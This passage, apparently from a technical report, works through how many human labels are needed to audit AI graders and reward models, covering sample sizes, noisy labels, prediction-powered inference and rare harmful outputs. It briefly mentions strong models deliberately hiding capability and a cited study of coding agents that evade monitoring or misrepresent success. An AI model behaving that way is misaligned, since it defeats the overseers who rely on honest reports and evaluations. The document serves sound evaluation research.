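| 65 | 100% | 70% | 75% | 70% |
| 257 | 90% | 77% | 77% | 79% |
| 1,025 | 30% | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| 4,097 | 0% | 87% | 88% | 87% |

When the budget is very small, weak labels work better because the developer cannot afford enough expert labels to teach the task. When the budget is large, expert labels alone work best. In between, the model can learn much of the task from weak labels, and a smaller number of expert labels improves the result. With a budget of 257, the best mix was roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 expert ones. Uncertainty sampling gained 2 points at that budget, which is within the margin of error, and it meant the experts could not start labelling until the first stage of training had finished.

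These thresholds depend on the model. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, 1,024 expert labels did not reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's full ability, but 256 brought out most of the 70-billion-parameter version's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten. The companies trained these models differently, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

The results may not carry over to human labels. The weak model had trained on 8,000 correct answers, which the budgets leave out. Inexpert people may make different mistakes from a small language model, and a model may be much less familiar with judging an AI agent's long piece of work than with answering exam questions. The results also depend on the strong model not deliberately hiding what it knows.

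The benchmarks were not reliable enough to measure accuracy above 99%, which some safety uses may require. Mallen and Belrose think expert labels could matter more at that level because they settle unusual cases, or could matter less if the model has already learned the task well. Skywork's experience with real annotators and preference data supports mixing the two kinds of label, since its model-labelled data improved much more with human guidance.

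### Why selected pairs cannot measure accuracy

Actively selected pairs are not a random sample, so a grader's accuracy on them can be very different from its accuracy overall. Suppose a reward model is right on 95% of clear pairs and 55% of near-ties, and near-ties make up a fifth of all pairs. Its overall accuracy is 87%. If a selection rule fills four fifths of the labelled set with near-ties, the model's accuracy on that set will be only 63%. A rule that favours clear pairs will overstate the model's accuracy.

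Weighting can correct this if every pair had some chance of being selected and the developer knows what that chance was. In the example, each clear pair should count four times and each near-tie a quarter of a time, which brings the estimate back to 87%. Weighting can't correct a rule that always takes the top 500, because the other pairs are never selected. It would be possible with a variant that *Reviving The Classics* mentions, which draws pairs at random but is more likely to choose higher-ranked ones.

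Actively selected labels are still training labels even if they are weighted, so a developer who plans to use them should set aside a random sample of pairs for auditing before the first round of selection.

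## How many labels does it take to measure a grader's accuracy?

If a grader is right about 90% of the time, about 385 randomly chosen audit labels are enough to measure its accuracy to within 3 percentage points, and about 3,460 are enough to measure it to within 1 point. These numbers hold only if the examples are independent and the labels are correct. Preference data rarely meet either condition, and two people who compare the same pairs of responses often disagree on a quarter or more of the pairs.

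### The binomial calculation

Score each audited example 1 if the grader's verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not. If the grader's true accuracy is p, each score has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of n independent scores has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error. In about 95% of random samples, the measured accuracy falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. Setting 1.96 standard errors equal to the desired margin m and solving for n gives

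n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / m²

With p = 0.9 and m = 0.03, this is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 385.

| True accuracy | Labels for ±5 points | Labels for ±3 points | Labels for ±1 point |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 70% | 323 | 897 | 8,068 |
| 80% | 246 | 683 | 6,147 |
| 90% | 139 | 385 | 3,458 |
| 95% | 73 | 203 | 1,825 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. The total number of outputs does not appear in the formula, so 385 labels give the same margin for a million outputs as for ten thousand. A developer who does not know p in advance can guess low, which leads to too many labels rather than too few. Rare harmful outputs need a separate and usually larger sample.

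The formula fails when the sample contains few errors. A grader that gets 50 out of 50 right has an estimated standard error of zero, yet an exact calculation shows that its true accuracy could be as low as 93%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) uses simulations to find which methods work with fewer than 100 examples. It warns against bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed data to estimate uncertainty, and its software does not report statistics on fewer than 15 labels. The paper also notes that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

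### Comparing two graders on the same examples

A developer often wants to know which of two graders is better. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of examples this takes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the developer needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V / δ²

where V is the variance of the difference on one example. Suppose both graders are right about 90% of the time and the developer tests each on its own random sample. The variances add up to 0.18, so detecting a 2-point difference takes about 3,530 labels per grader, or 7,060 in total.

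Testing both graders on the same examples takes far fewer labels, because an example that is hard for both no longer adds noise. The difference on each example is +1 if only the first grader is right, −1 if only the second is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. If the graders disagree on a share D of the examples, V is D − δ². With 10% disagreement and a 2-point difference in accuracy, V is 0.0996 and n is about 1,950. If disagreement drops to 5% and the difference stays at 2 points, n falls to about 970. A 1-point difference at 10% disagreement would still take about 7,840 examples.

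When the only possible verdicts are A and B, the developer can run both graders on all 1,950 examples and have annotators label only the disagreements, about 195 of them. Where the graders agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so labelling those examples would not change the difference in accuracy between them. If the first grader is 2 points better, it will be right on about 60% of the disagreements. The 195 labels do not show how accurate either grader is, however, because both could be wrong on any number of the other 1,755 examples.

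A judge may also give different verdicts on the same example between runs. Running it several times and averaging its scores on each example removes some of this noise without using more human labels. In one of Miller's worked examples, with 198 questions, going from one run to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 points to 7.5. That example assumes a lot of variation between runs, and averaging would help little if the judge nearly always gave the same verdict. Ten runs on 198 examples still provide only 198 independent examples, so each example's scores have to be averaged before calculating the standard error.

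Prompt wording and the choice of judge model add further variation. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that standard errors that ignored these factors were 53% to 70% too small in applications to safety and political ideology, so the corrected margins were two to three times as wide. An audit that covers only one judge and prompt can leave this variation out.

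### Examples that share a prompt or an annotator

Five comparisons of answers to the same prompt are less informative than five comparisons from different prompts, because a grader that misunderstands the prompt may get all five wrong. If each prompt supplies k comparisons, and ρ is the correlation between the grader's scores on two comparisons from the same prompt, the number of labels needed grows by a factor of

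1 + (k − 1)ρ

With five comparisons per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, and the 385 labels become 847.

Miller measured the effect on three public tests, using Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. The variance was about nine times as large, so the test was as precise as one with about 1,030 independent questions. On RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage, the correct standard error was 1.1 times the naive one.

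Annotators create the same problem, because a person's habits affect every label they give. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, studied this using social-media comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20. They simulated one model whose answers followed the raters' and another with 30% of its answers randomly altered. Finding a significant difference in accuracy between the two took 500 ratings when the simulation ignored the batches and 2,500 when it kept each batch and its raters together.

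The fivefold increase is approximate because the team tried only a few budgets, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 ratings. The true factor could be anywhere from two to ten. For some other measures, such as F1, the budget only doubled. The cheapest protection is to audit one comparison per prompt and spread the work at random over many annotators. Otherwise, to calculate the right standard error, the developer needs a record of who labelled what.

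### When the human labels are wrong

Suppose a grader is right 95% of the time, and the audit labels are wrong 10% of the time, independently of the grader's mistakes. The grader matches the label when both are right (0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855) or both are wrong (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005), so it appears to be 86% accurate. A perfect grader would score 90%. In general, with true accuracy a and label error rate e,

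apparent accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A developer who knows e can work backwards:

a = (apparent accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

Here that gives (0.86 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.95. But dividing by 0.80 widens the margin of error. Measuring this grader's accuracy to within 3 points would take about 800 labels with a 10% error rate, compared with 203 error-free ones. The result is also sensitive to e. If the developer believed 8% of the labels were wrong, the corrected accuracy would be 92.9%, and at 12% it would be 97.4%.

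The correction fails when the grader and the annotators make the same mistakes. The grader appears 95% accurate if it errs only on examples where the label is also wrong, and 85% accurate if it never errs on those examples. The grader and the annotators probably share some mistakes, because close pairs are hard for both and both may favour longer answers. Correcting as if the errors were independent would then overstate the grader's accuracy.

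Since nobody knows the true labels, developers usually estimate e from how often annotators agree. If two annotators err independently at the same rate e, they agree on a fraction 1 − 2e(1 − e) of the examples. The table applies this formula to several preference studies.

| What people compared | Agreement | Implied error per label |
|---|---:|---:|
| Responses from two language models | almost 80% | 11% |
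| Summaries | 76% | 14% |
| Responses to general instructions | 73% | 16% |
| Personalised responses, same person three days later | 68% | 20% |
| Long research reports | 63% | 25% |

The top figure comes from *TaP* (2025), which checked 300 pairs. Shen and colleagues cite the next two in their comparison of preference datasets, and the 73% comes from InstructGPT. If 16% of labels are wrong, a perfect grader would match 84% of individual labels. InstructGPT's reward model scored 69.6% on new labellers, which would then correspond to a true accuracy of about 79%. This conversion is rough because it assumes that every pair is equally hard to label.

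*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how often people agree with themselves. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of them. They were more consistent when they had first called a response "much better" (73.9%) than "slightly better" (58.6%), though with so few comparisons this difference could be chance. The researchers then tested models only on the "much better" pairs, which gives cleaner labels but probably also makes the test easier than ordinary use.

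In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), annotators of long research reports raised their agreement from 63% to about 85% by discussing the cases. The team discarded the pairs on which annotators still disagreed, so a grader's accuracy on the remaining pairs does not apply to the discarded ones. The 85% also cannot be used in the formula above, which assumes that annotators judge independently.

Language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time in *TaP*, though some of that agreement could come from shared mistakes. People sometimes disagree without anyone being wrong. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) treats the spread of human answers as the target instead of assuming one true label. If 60% of people prefer response A and 40% prefer B, more labels will measure that split more precisely but will not remove it.

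### What repeated labelling buys

If each label is right with probability q and errors are independent, the majority of three labels is right with probability 3q² − 2q³. At q = 0.9 this is 97.2%, so the label error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. The grader that appeared 86% accurate would then appear 92.5% accurate.

When choosing between two graders, it is better to label new examples than to label the same ones again. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that, with a large enough label budget, one label per example gives the best chance of identifying the better of two binary classifiers. They also numerically checked nearly five billion combinations of accuracy, label quality and budget, and one label per example was consistently best.

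If each label is correct with probability q, random label errors multiply the observed accuracy gap between two graders by 2q − 1. Taking the majority of three labels per example enlarges the observed gap by a factor of 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is never more than 1.5. Spending the same money on single labels for three times as many examples is always better, because it divides the standard error by √3, or about 1.73.

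In the earlier comparison, labels that are 90% accurate shrink the measured difference from 2 points to 1.6. Detecting that difference takes about 3,060 examples with one label each, or about 2,190 examples with three labels each, which raises the total to about 6,580 labels.

The theorem can fail if label errors systematically favour the worse grader, or if unlabelled examples are expensive, as they might be when each one is a long piece of work by an AI agent. It also assumes that every example has a right answer that annotators are more likely than not to give.

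Pandita and colleagues found that one rating per comment was best for comparing accuracy on toxicity data, but 40 ratings per conversation were best on 350 chatbot conversations rated for safety. They built their simulated models from human ratings, so collecting more ratings per conversation also made the models' answers steadier. More human ratings would not change a real grader's verdicts, so the chatbot result is weak evidence for labelling each audit example 40 times.

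Collecting more examples does not remove the bias that wrong labels cause in a measurement of one grader's accuracy. To correct for that bias, a developer can label every example once and have a random subset independently labelled a second time. The subset gives an estimate of the label error rate, e, and this costs less than labelling every example three times.

### Testing a reward model under realistic changes

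A random sample measures accuracy only on inputs like those in the sample. Real users make typing errors and paste in links, and policies change their style during training. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used pairs that already had labels to test whether such changes weaken a reward model's judgements.

They made ten kinds of change. Five affected the prompt: extra quotation marks, odd spacing around punctuation, a random username, a random web link, and typing errors. The other five affected the responses: synonyms, a longer version, a version with headings and lists, a translation, and a translation that was also longer and more structured. The test then works as follows:

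1. For each pair, calculate the probability that the reward model gives to the preferred response, σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), before and after the change.
2. Subtract the second probability from the first, then divide the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops. This is the effect size.
3. Flip the signs of the drops at random many times, and count how often the test statistic is at least as large as the real one. If the change had no systematic effect, a drop would be as likely as a rise, so a large real value would be unusual.
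4. Adjust for the number of tests, to limit the expected share of false alarms among the reported failures.

A reward model fails the test if the drop is statistically significant and the effect size exceeds a margin the user chooses. The test needs few pairs because each pair serves as its own control. About 155 independent pairs give an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.2 in a single test at the 5% level.

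The team audited 26 reward models on RM-Bench. On ordinary chat, confidence in the preferred response fell significantly for 22 of them under at least one change, and for 15 under changes to both prompts and responses. (The paper's text gives 21 for both, which does not match its detailed results.) The safety results cover requests that only look harmful, which a model should answer, and harmful ones, which it should refuse. The table shows how many of the 26 models had a significant drop in confidence. Chance alone would produce about one per cell.

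| Change | Safe requests that look harmful | Harmful requests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Typing errors in the prompt | 17 | 11 |
| Random web link after the prompt | 13 | 6 |
| Synonyms in the responses | 14 | 17 |
| Translated responses | 16 | 13 |

Translation affected safety judgements much more than judgements of maths and code, where it significantly affected only five and four models respectively. Drops were more frequent and larger on the safety examples in RewardBench 2 than on those in RM-Bench.

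A reward model's confidence can drop significantly without producing more wrong verdicts. If it fell from 99% to 97% on nearly every pair, the effect size would be large but no verdict would change. Zang and colleagues argue that confidence matters anyway, because training uses the scores. They trained policies with ten of the reward models, with and without the changes, and had GPT-5 compare the results. Reward models with higher risk on their test tended to produce policies with lower win rates when trained under the changes (a rank correlation of −0.88). The change in accuracy was not significantly correlated with win rate (−0.26). But they had picked five low-risk and five high-risk models, which tends to inflate a correlation. They also used only chat prompts, so the result may not hold for safety.

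The method saves labels only if the original label is still right after the change, and the paper's examples show that it may not be. One response correctly says that if the first of a month is a Monday, the 23rd is a Tuesday. The longer version, which should have kept the same content, says it is a Wednesday. A drop in the reward model's confidence in that response would be correct. People therefore need to check a random sample of the changed pairs, which takes further audit labels.

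## Can model verdicts make a small set of human labels go further?

Model verdicts can reduce the number of human labels needed, but by at most a factor of two when the model giving the verdicts is no more accurate than the model being tested. High agreement between the model's verdicts and people's does not guarantee a reduction that large. People still have to label a random sample, and the methods for combining their labels with model verdicts become unreliable with fewer than about 30 labels.

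### Prediction-powered inference

A developer can roughly estimate how often a grader is right by having a second model cheaply judge the same cases and measuring how often the two agree. This estimate is biased because the second model also makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to estimate the bias and remove it.

Each case has two scores. The score h is 1 if the human label shows that the grader was right, and 0 otherwise. The score m is 1 if the second model agrees with the grader, and 0 otherwise. The developer has both scores for n randomly chosen cases, and only m for another N cases. The estimate of the grader's accuracy is

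average of m over the N cases + average of (h − m) over the n cases

Suppose the second model agrees with the grader on 82% of 10,000 unlabelled cases. On 200 labelled cases, it agrees with the grader 84% of the time, and the grader matches the human labels 92% of the time. The second model therefore understated the grader's accuracy by 8 points, and the corrected estimate is 82 + 8 = 90%.

The variance of this estimate is

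Var(m)/N + Var(h − m)/n

Adding model verdicts shrinks the first term towards zero, but shrinking the second takes more human labels. The combined estimate can even have higher variance than one based on the human labels alone. If the grader and the second model are each right 90% of the time and err independently, Var(h − m) is 0.0936, while Var(h) is 0.09.

A weight λ on the model verdicts fixes this:

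average of h + λ · (average of m over the N cases − average of m over the n cases)

In the example, the second model agreed with the grader slightly more often on the labelled cases than on the rest, which suggests that the labelled cases were a little easier than average. The best weight here is about 0.49, which lowers the estimate from 92% to 91%. With the best weight, the variance is

Var(h)/n · ( 1 − ρ² · N/(N + n) )

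where ρ is the correlation between h and m. This is never larger than the variance from human labels alone.

Skipping the correction can put graders in the wrong order. Suppose several graders are right on every case the second model gets right and differ only on the cases it gets wrong. The more accurate a grader is, the less often the second model agrees with it, so ranking graders by agreement completely reverses their true order. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved this in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. When they used Llama-3 70B's answers to the MMLU exam as the answer key for ten leading models, the resulting ranking was badly out of order, even though Llama was 79% accurate.

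### The factor-of-two limit

The sample-efficiency factor is the number of times more human labels a developer would need to get the same precision without model verdicts. With unlimited verdicts, the variance formula gives a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method can beat this when both scores are yes-or-no, the labelled cases are a random sample, and the method uses only each case's scores. They also proved that if the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the tested model's score, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the factor is at most 2.

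In a grader audit with verdicts of A or B, the second model's agreement with the truth is its accuracy. The factor is therefore at most 2 if the second model is no more accurate than the grader. For example, suppose the grader is wrong on 10% of cases, and the second model disagrees with it on all of those and on another 10% where the grader is right. The second model is then correct in only half of its disagreements, and the factor is 1.8.

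If the second model makes ε times as many mistakes as the grader, with ε below 1, the limit rises to 2/ε. The table applies these formulas to a grader that is right 90% of the time, assuming unlimited verdicts from the second model.

| Second model | Factor | Human labels for ±3 points |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1 | 385 |
| 90% accurate, shares half of the grader's errors | 1.25 | 309 |
| 90% accurate, independent errors | 1.64 | 235 |
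| 95% accurate, independent errors | 2.53 | 152 |

Shared errors remove most of the benefit, which is a reason to choose a second model from a different family.

In practice, the savings were mostly below the limit. On MMLU, the factor stayed under 2 for every pair of models except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2 7B. On Zheng and colleagues' expert votes from MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it stayed below 2 for all six chatbots, though it came close for some. With Llama-3.1 405B as the judge on MMLU, using the probability it gave to each answer, instead of only its top choice, raised the factors. They stayed below 2 for the strongest models but slightly exceeded 2 for Llama-3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge.

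According to Dorner and colleagues, the limit does not apply when judging an answer is much easier than producing it, when there is plenty of data to train a specialised evaluator, or when the model under test is weak. Dividing the cases into groups before sampling may also help, but even then the second model rarely more than doubled the value of the labels in their experiments.

The first exception is less useful for auditing a grader, because the grader and the second model are doing the same task. The second model would need some other advantage, such as a reference answer, search tools or more time to reason. A developer with a clearly better model could use it as the grader, but may be able to afford it only for an audit and not for every training step.

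### Why 98.9% agreement gives a factor of only 1.7

The same method can estimate how often a policy produces harmful outputs. The grader now supplies the cheap verdicts, and people label a random sample of outputs. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, give the squared correlation as

ρ² = (r − f)² · θ(1 − θ) / ( F(1 − F) )

where θ is the share of outputs that are harmful, r is the grader's recall, f is the share of harmless outputs it wrongly flags, and F is the share of all outputs it flags.

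A grader with 90% recall and 99% specificity catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 1% of outputs are harmful, then in a set of 10,000 it flags 90 of the 100 harmful outputs and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. It agrees with people on 98.9% of outputs, yet more than half of its flags are wrong. The formula gives ρ² = 0.42 and a factor of 1.7.

| Share harmful | Agreement with people | Share flagged | ρ² | Factor |
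|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 94.5% | 45.5% | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 98.1% | 9.9% | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 1% | 98.9% | 1.9% | 0.42 | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 1.1% | 0.07 | 1.1 |

As harmful outputs become rarer, the grader agrees with people more often because nearly all outputs are harmless and easy to agree on. The factor still falls, because false alarms start to outnumber the outputs that are actually harmful. At 1% prevalence the factor-of-two limit already applies, since the policy is safe 99% of the time and the grader agrees with people slightly less often than that.

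Raising recall to 100% would increase the factor only to 1.99. Cutting false alarms to a tenth of their current rate while keeping recall at 90% would increase it to 5.2.

Even a grader with high agreement may not make the human labels go any further. If 1% of outputs were harmful, a grader that flagged 1% of outputs at random would agree with people 98% of the time and would, on average, report the right share of harmful outputs. But its verdicts would be uncorrelated with the human labels, so the factor would be 1.

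### Correcting for known error rates

Another method starts from the grader's error rates. If the grader flags a share F of outputs, the true share of harmful outputs is

θ = (F − f) / (r − f)

In the example, this gives (0.0189 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 1%. Epidemiologists have used the formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They estimate r and f from a set of human-labelled examples and add the uncertainty in both to the margin of error.

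The developer could instead use those labels to estimate θ directly. With many labels from a random sample and unlimited verdicts, the correction has the lower variance only if

θ(1 − θ) ≥ [ (1 − θ) · f(1 − f) + θ · r(1 − r) ] / (r − f)²

The example fails this test because the left side is 0.0099 and the right side is 0.0135. The correction would need 36% more labels than counting harmful outputs in the human sample. When recall and specificity are equal, the correction doesn't help at any prevalence unless both are at least 85%. At 90%, it helps only if between 17% and 83% of outputs are harmful.

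The inequality simplifies to ρ² ≥ 0.5. The correction's sample-efficiency factor is ρ²/(1 − ρ²), which is always 1 less than the factor for weighted prediction-powered inference. In the example, it is 0.73 instead of 1.73. The factor is lower because the correction uses the human labels only to measure the grader's errors, not to estimate directly how common harmful outputs are. When Dorner and colleagues' limit applies, this correction therefore cannot do better than human labels alone.

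Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena. None met the condition, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another test of chatbot responses.

Unlike the basic form of prediction-powered inference, error-rate correction still works when harmful outputs are more common in the labelled set than in use. Suppose a developer labels a set that is half harmful, to get enough harmful examples to measure recall, and the grader flags 4.5 percentage points too few outputs in that set. Basic prediction-powered inference would add 4.5 points to the 1.9% that the grader flags in use, giving 6.4% instead of the true 1%. The error-rate formula still gives 1% if recall and the false-alarm rate are the same in the labelled set as in use. That is a strong assumption if the harmful examples in the labelled set are more blatant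 than those in use.

A developer may only need to know whether the failure rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert a limit on harmful outputs into a limit on flagged outputs. With the example grader, a limit of 5% harmful corresponds to flagging 0.01 + 0.89 × 0.05 = 5.45% of outputs. The policy passes only if the flagged share is below that by a margin that covers the uncertainty in the grader's error rates. Their test had less power than variants of prediction-powered inference, but they accept this because it gives explicit estimates of the grader's errors. With 100 human labels and 10,000 verdicts, all the practical methods did worse than a test given the grader's true error rates.

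### How many cases people need to review

These methods allow a developer to calculate the number of human labels before collecting them. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, describes a two-stage design in which a model judges all N cases, and people then review a random sample of them. Let n* be the number of labels that the audit would need without a model. The number of human reviews needed is

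n = N(1 − ρ²) / ( N/n* − ρ² )

In Kim's example, n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.7. People need to review 65 cases if the model judges 2,000, and 93 if it judges 400. However many cases the model judges, people must review at least n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here.

A ρ² of 0.7 is optimistic for auditing a strong grader. Where the factor-of-two limit applies, people must review at least half of n*. In the example where the grader and second model are each 90% accurate and make independent errors, n* is 385 and ρ² is 0.39, so people would need to review 245 of 3,850 cases.

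The main risk is overestimating ρ² in a pilot. If the true value in Kim's example were 0.5, the 65 reviews would be worth only about 126 labels instead of 200. Small pilots make this mistake likely. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.65 measured on 30 cases is compatible with a true correlation from 0.38 to 0.82, so each review could be worth between 1.2 and 3 labels. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value of ρ². A wrong guess makes the estimate less precise than planned but does not bias it, because the developer knows each case's chance of being reviewed.

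People can also review a larger share of the cases that the model judges poorly. Kim considers two groups of 500 cases, with ρ² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other, and the same target of 200 effective labels. The best plan reviews 33 cases in the first group and 61 in the second, 94 in total. Reviewing the same share of each group would take 101. A badly split plan with the same precision reviews 150 in the first group and 45 in the second, 195 in total. In Kim's calculations, the best plan needed at most 12.9% fewer reviews than equal shares.

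### Sampling by reported confidence

Dividing cases into groups can make labels go further even without a second model. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) grouped a model's answers by the confidence it had reported in them. They sampled answers at random within each group and weighted each group's accuracy by the group's size. The grouping helps as long as the confidence figures separate answers that are more often right from answers that are more often wrong, even if the figures themselves are inaccurate.

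They tested this on 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where GPT-5.5 was right 80.5% of the time. They simulated 5,000 audits of 200 labels each. The typical error was 2.46 percentage points when each group's share of the labels matched its share of the answers. It was 4.56 points when every group got the same number of labels, because too many labels went to small groups and too few to the largest ones. The theoretical best allocation, which requires knowing each group's accuracy beforehand, had a typical error of 2.41 points.

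A simple random sample of 200 labels would have a typical error of about 2.76 points. Proportional sampling by confidence therefore made 200 labels as accurate as a simple random sample of about 250, while equal allocation made them only as accurate as one of about 73. An auditor could group a grader's verdicts by its reported confidence, or a reward model's verdicts by the size of the score difference.

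Choi and colleagues also tested whether judges could reduce the number of labels needed. Eight models checked one another's answers, giving 56 pairs. The judge saved labels in only six pairs on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro, which adds images. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but the sample-efficiency factor was 0.25. The highest factor, 1.45, came when GPT-5.5 checked Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model.

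These results are for error-rate correction, so they understate what judges can contribute. Weighted prediction-powered inference would always do at least as well as human labels alone in large samples, and its factor could be up to 1 higher than those reported. For Claude Sonnet 5 checking GPT-5.5, the factor would still be at most 1.25. However, the study assumed the best possible mix of right and wrong answers in the labelled set and did not count the work of finding them.

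Judge calls also cost money. Among the six pairs that saved labels, using the judge saved money only if a human label cost more than $0.09 in the best case and $21.55 in the worst.

### With very few labels

Model verdicts cannot replace every human label. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that pairwise verdicts alone cannot show how much a judge favours long answers. Every predicted verdict stays the same if the assumed quality of all the long answers rises and the judge's assumed preference for length falls by the same amount. On 48 sets of real verdicts, collecting 26 times as many comparisons did not help separate answer quality from the judge's preference for length. To measure this bias, a developer needs some trusted labels or has to show the judge the same content at different lengths.

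Formulas for large samples are too optimistic when there are only a few dozen labels, because the developer has to estimate both the weight λ and the judge's errors from the same small set. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition in a comparison, and his software pulls λ towards a more stable value when there are few labels. In simulations with 1,000 judged cases and a ρ² of 0.4, the labels were as useful as about 1.5 times as many, on average across different tests and types of data. With a ρ² of 0.2, the gain could be as small as 6%, and he advises against using a judge below that level.

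If the judge matches every human label in a small sample, the correction and its estimated uncertainty are both zero. Arawjo suggests adding two invented cases per condition, with one mistake in each direction, and disclosing that they were added.

Skipping the correction because agreement is high is worse. In Arawjo's simulations, using uncorrected scores on a five-point scale to compare two conditions was most likely to produce a false difference when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". For yes-or-no verdicts, the risk fell as agreement rose, but a strongly biased judge with a Cohen's κ (agreement adjusted for chance) of 0.81 still gave false positives about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. This is probably because even a small bias can look statistically significant when the judge makes little random error.

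Some methods accept a little bias in exchange for less variance. Shen and colleagues estimate the failure rate, recall and false-alarm rate together, but restrict recall and the false-alarm rate to ranges that are plausible given the human labels. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly as much as 10% more labels would. When they also grouped cases by the judge's confidence, the total reduction reached about 30% on the SafeRLHF data when labels were scarce, equivalent to about 40% more labels. If failures are rare, the range for the false-alarm rate matters more than the range for recall. At 1% prevalence, an error in the assumed false-alarm rate causes 99 times as much bias as an equal error in the assumed recall.

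Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, go further and choose which cases people label. Their goal is to estimate the correlation between a judge's ratings and human ratings. The method has three steps:

1. Draw 20 random sets of cases, each as large as the labelling budget.
2. In each set, measure how well the judge agrees with several other models, and compare this with their agreement on all the cases.
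3. Have people label the set in which the two figures are closest.

The team tested five judges on 15 sets of human ratings, using 5 to 50 labels. The average error was 18.7% lower than when the items to label were chosen at random, and reaching the same error took 32.5% fewer labels. The advantage was largest with the fewest labels.

The benefit is much less dependable in any one audit. When results were averaged over 40 trials, the method beat random selection in 84% of the combinations of judge, dataset, budget and measure. In individual trials it beat random selection only 54% of the time, and with 50 labels the two were about even. The method also relies on models differing from each other in similar ways to how they differ from people, and it gives no valid margin of error. It may still help in deciding early on whether a judge is worth developing further.

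## How many labels does it take to check rare safety-relevant cases?

Checking a grader's recall on rare harmful outputs can take tens or hundreds of thousands of labels if outputs are sampled at random, because almost all of them will be harmless. Checking its overall accuracy takes only a few hundred. Auditors can get by with far fewer labels for recall if they choose which outputs to label, but each way of choosing leaves something unmeasured, usually the harmful outputs that least resemble the known ones.

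### What random sampling costs

Suppose one output in 1,000 is harmful and an auditor wants to measure the grader's recall, the share of harmful outputs it flags. If true recall is 90%, 100 harmful outputs are enough to measure it to within about 6 percentage points. A random sample needs about 100,000 outputs to contain that many, and labelling them at one minute each takes about 1,700 hours. Narrowing the margin to 3 points takes 385 harmful outputs, and therefore about 385,000 labels.

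Model verdicts help little at this prevalence, even for the easier task of estimating how common harmful outputs are. The sample-efficiency factor was 1.1 for the grader described earlier, which had 90% recall and 99% specificity.

Some worrying behaviours are much more common than this. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026, for the research organisation Transluce) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of misrepresenting success. At that rate, labelling 5,000 random sessions would find about 100 cases of each. But *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* points out that people query some models billions of times a day, so even very rare failures will happen.

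### The rule of three

An auditor who finds no harmful outputs in a sample can still put an upper limit on how common they are. If a share p of all outputs is harmful, the chance that n random outputs are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

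p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n randomly sampled cases contain no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. So 300 clean labels support a rate below about 1%, and 3,000 support a rate below about 0.1%. The exact number for 1% is 299, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05.

Even a good policy can fail such a test. If the true rate of harmful outputs is 0.5%, a sample of 299 has a 22% chance of containing none, and if the rate is 0.1%, the chance is 74%. If the sample contains one harmful output, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 and the upper limit rises from 1% to 1.6%. The auditor should choose the sample size in advance, because adding labels after a bad result until the limit looks acceptable makes the 95% figure wrong.

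The rule also assumes that annotators recognise every harmful output they read. If they recognise only 80%, the auditor needs 25% more clean labels for the same limit. Marking a harmless output as harmful takes less work to fix, because a second person can recheck the few outputs that annotators marked.

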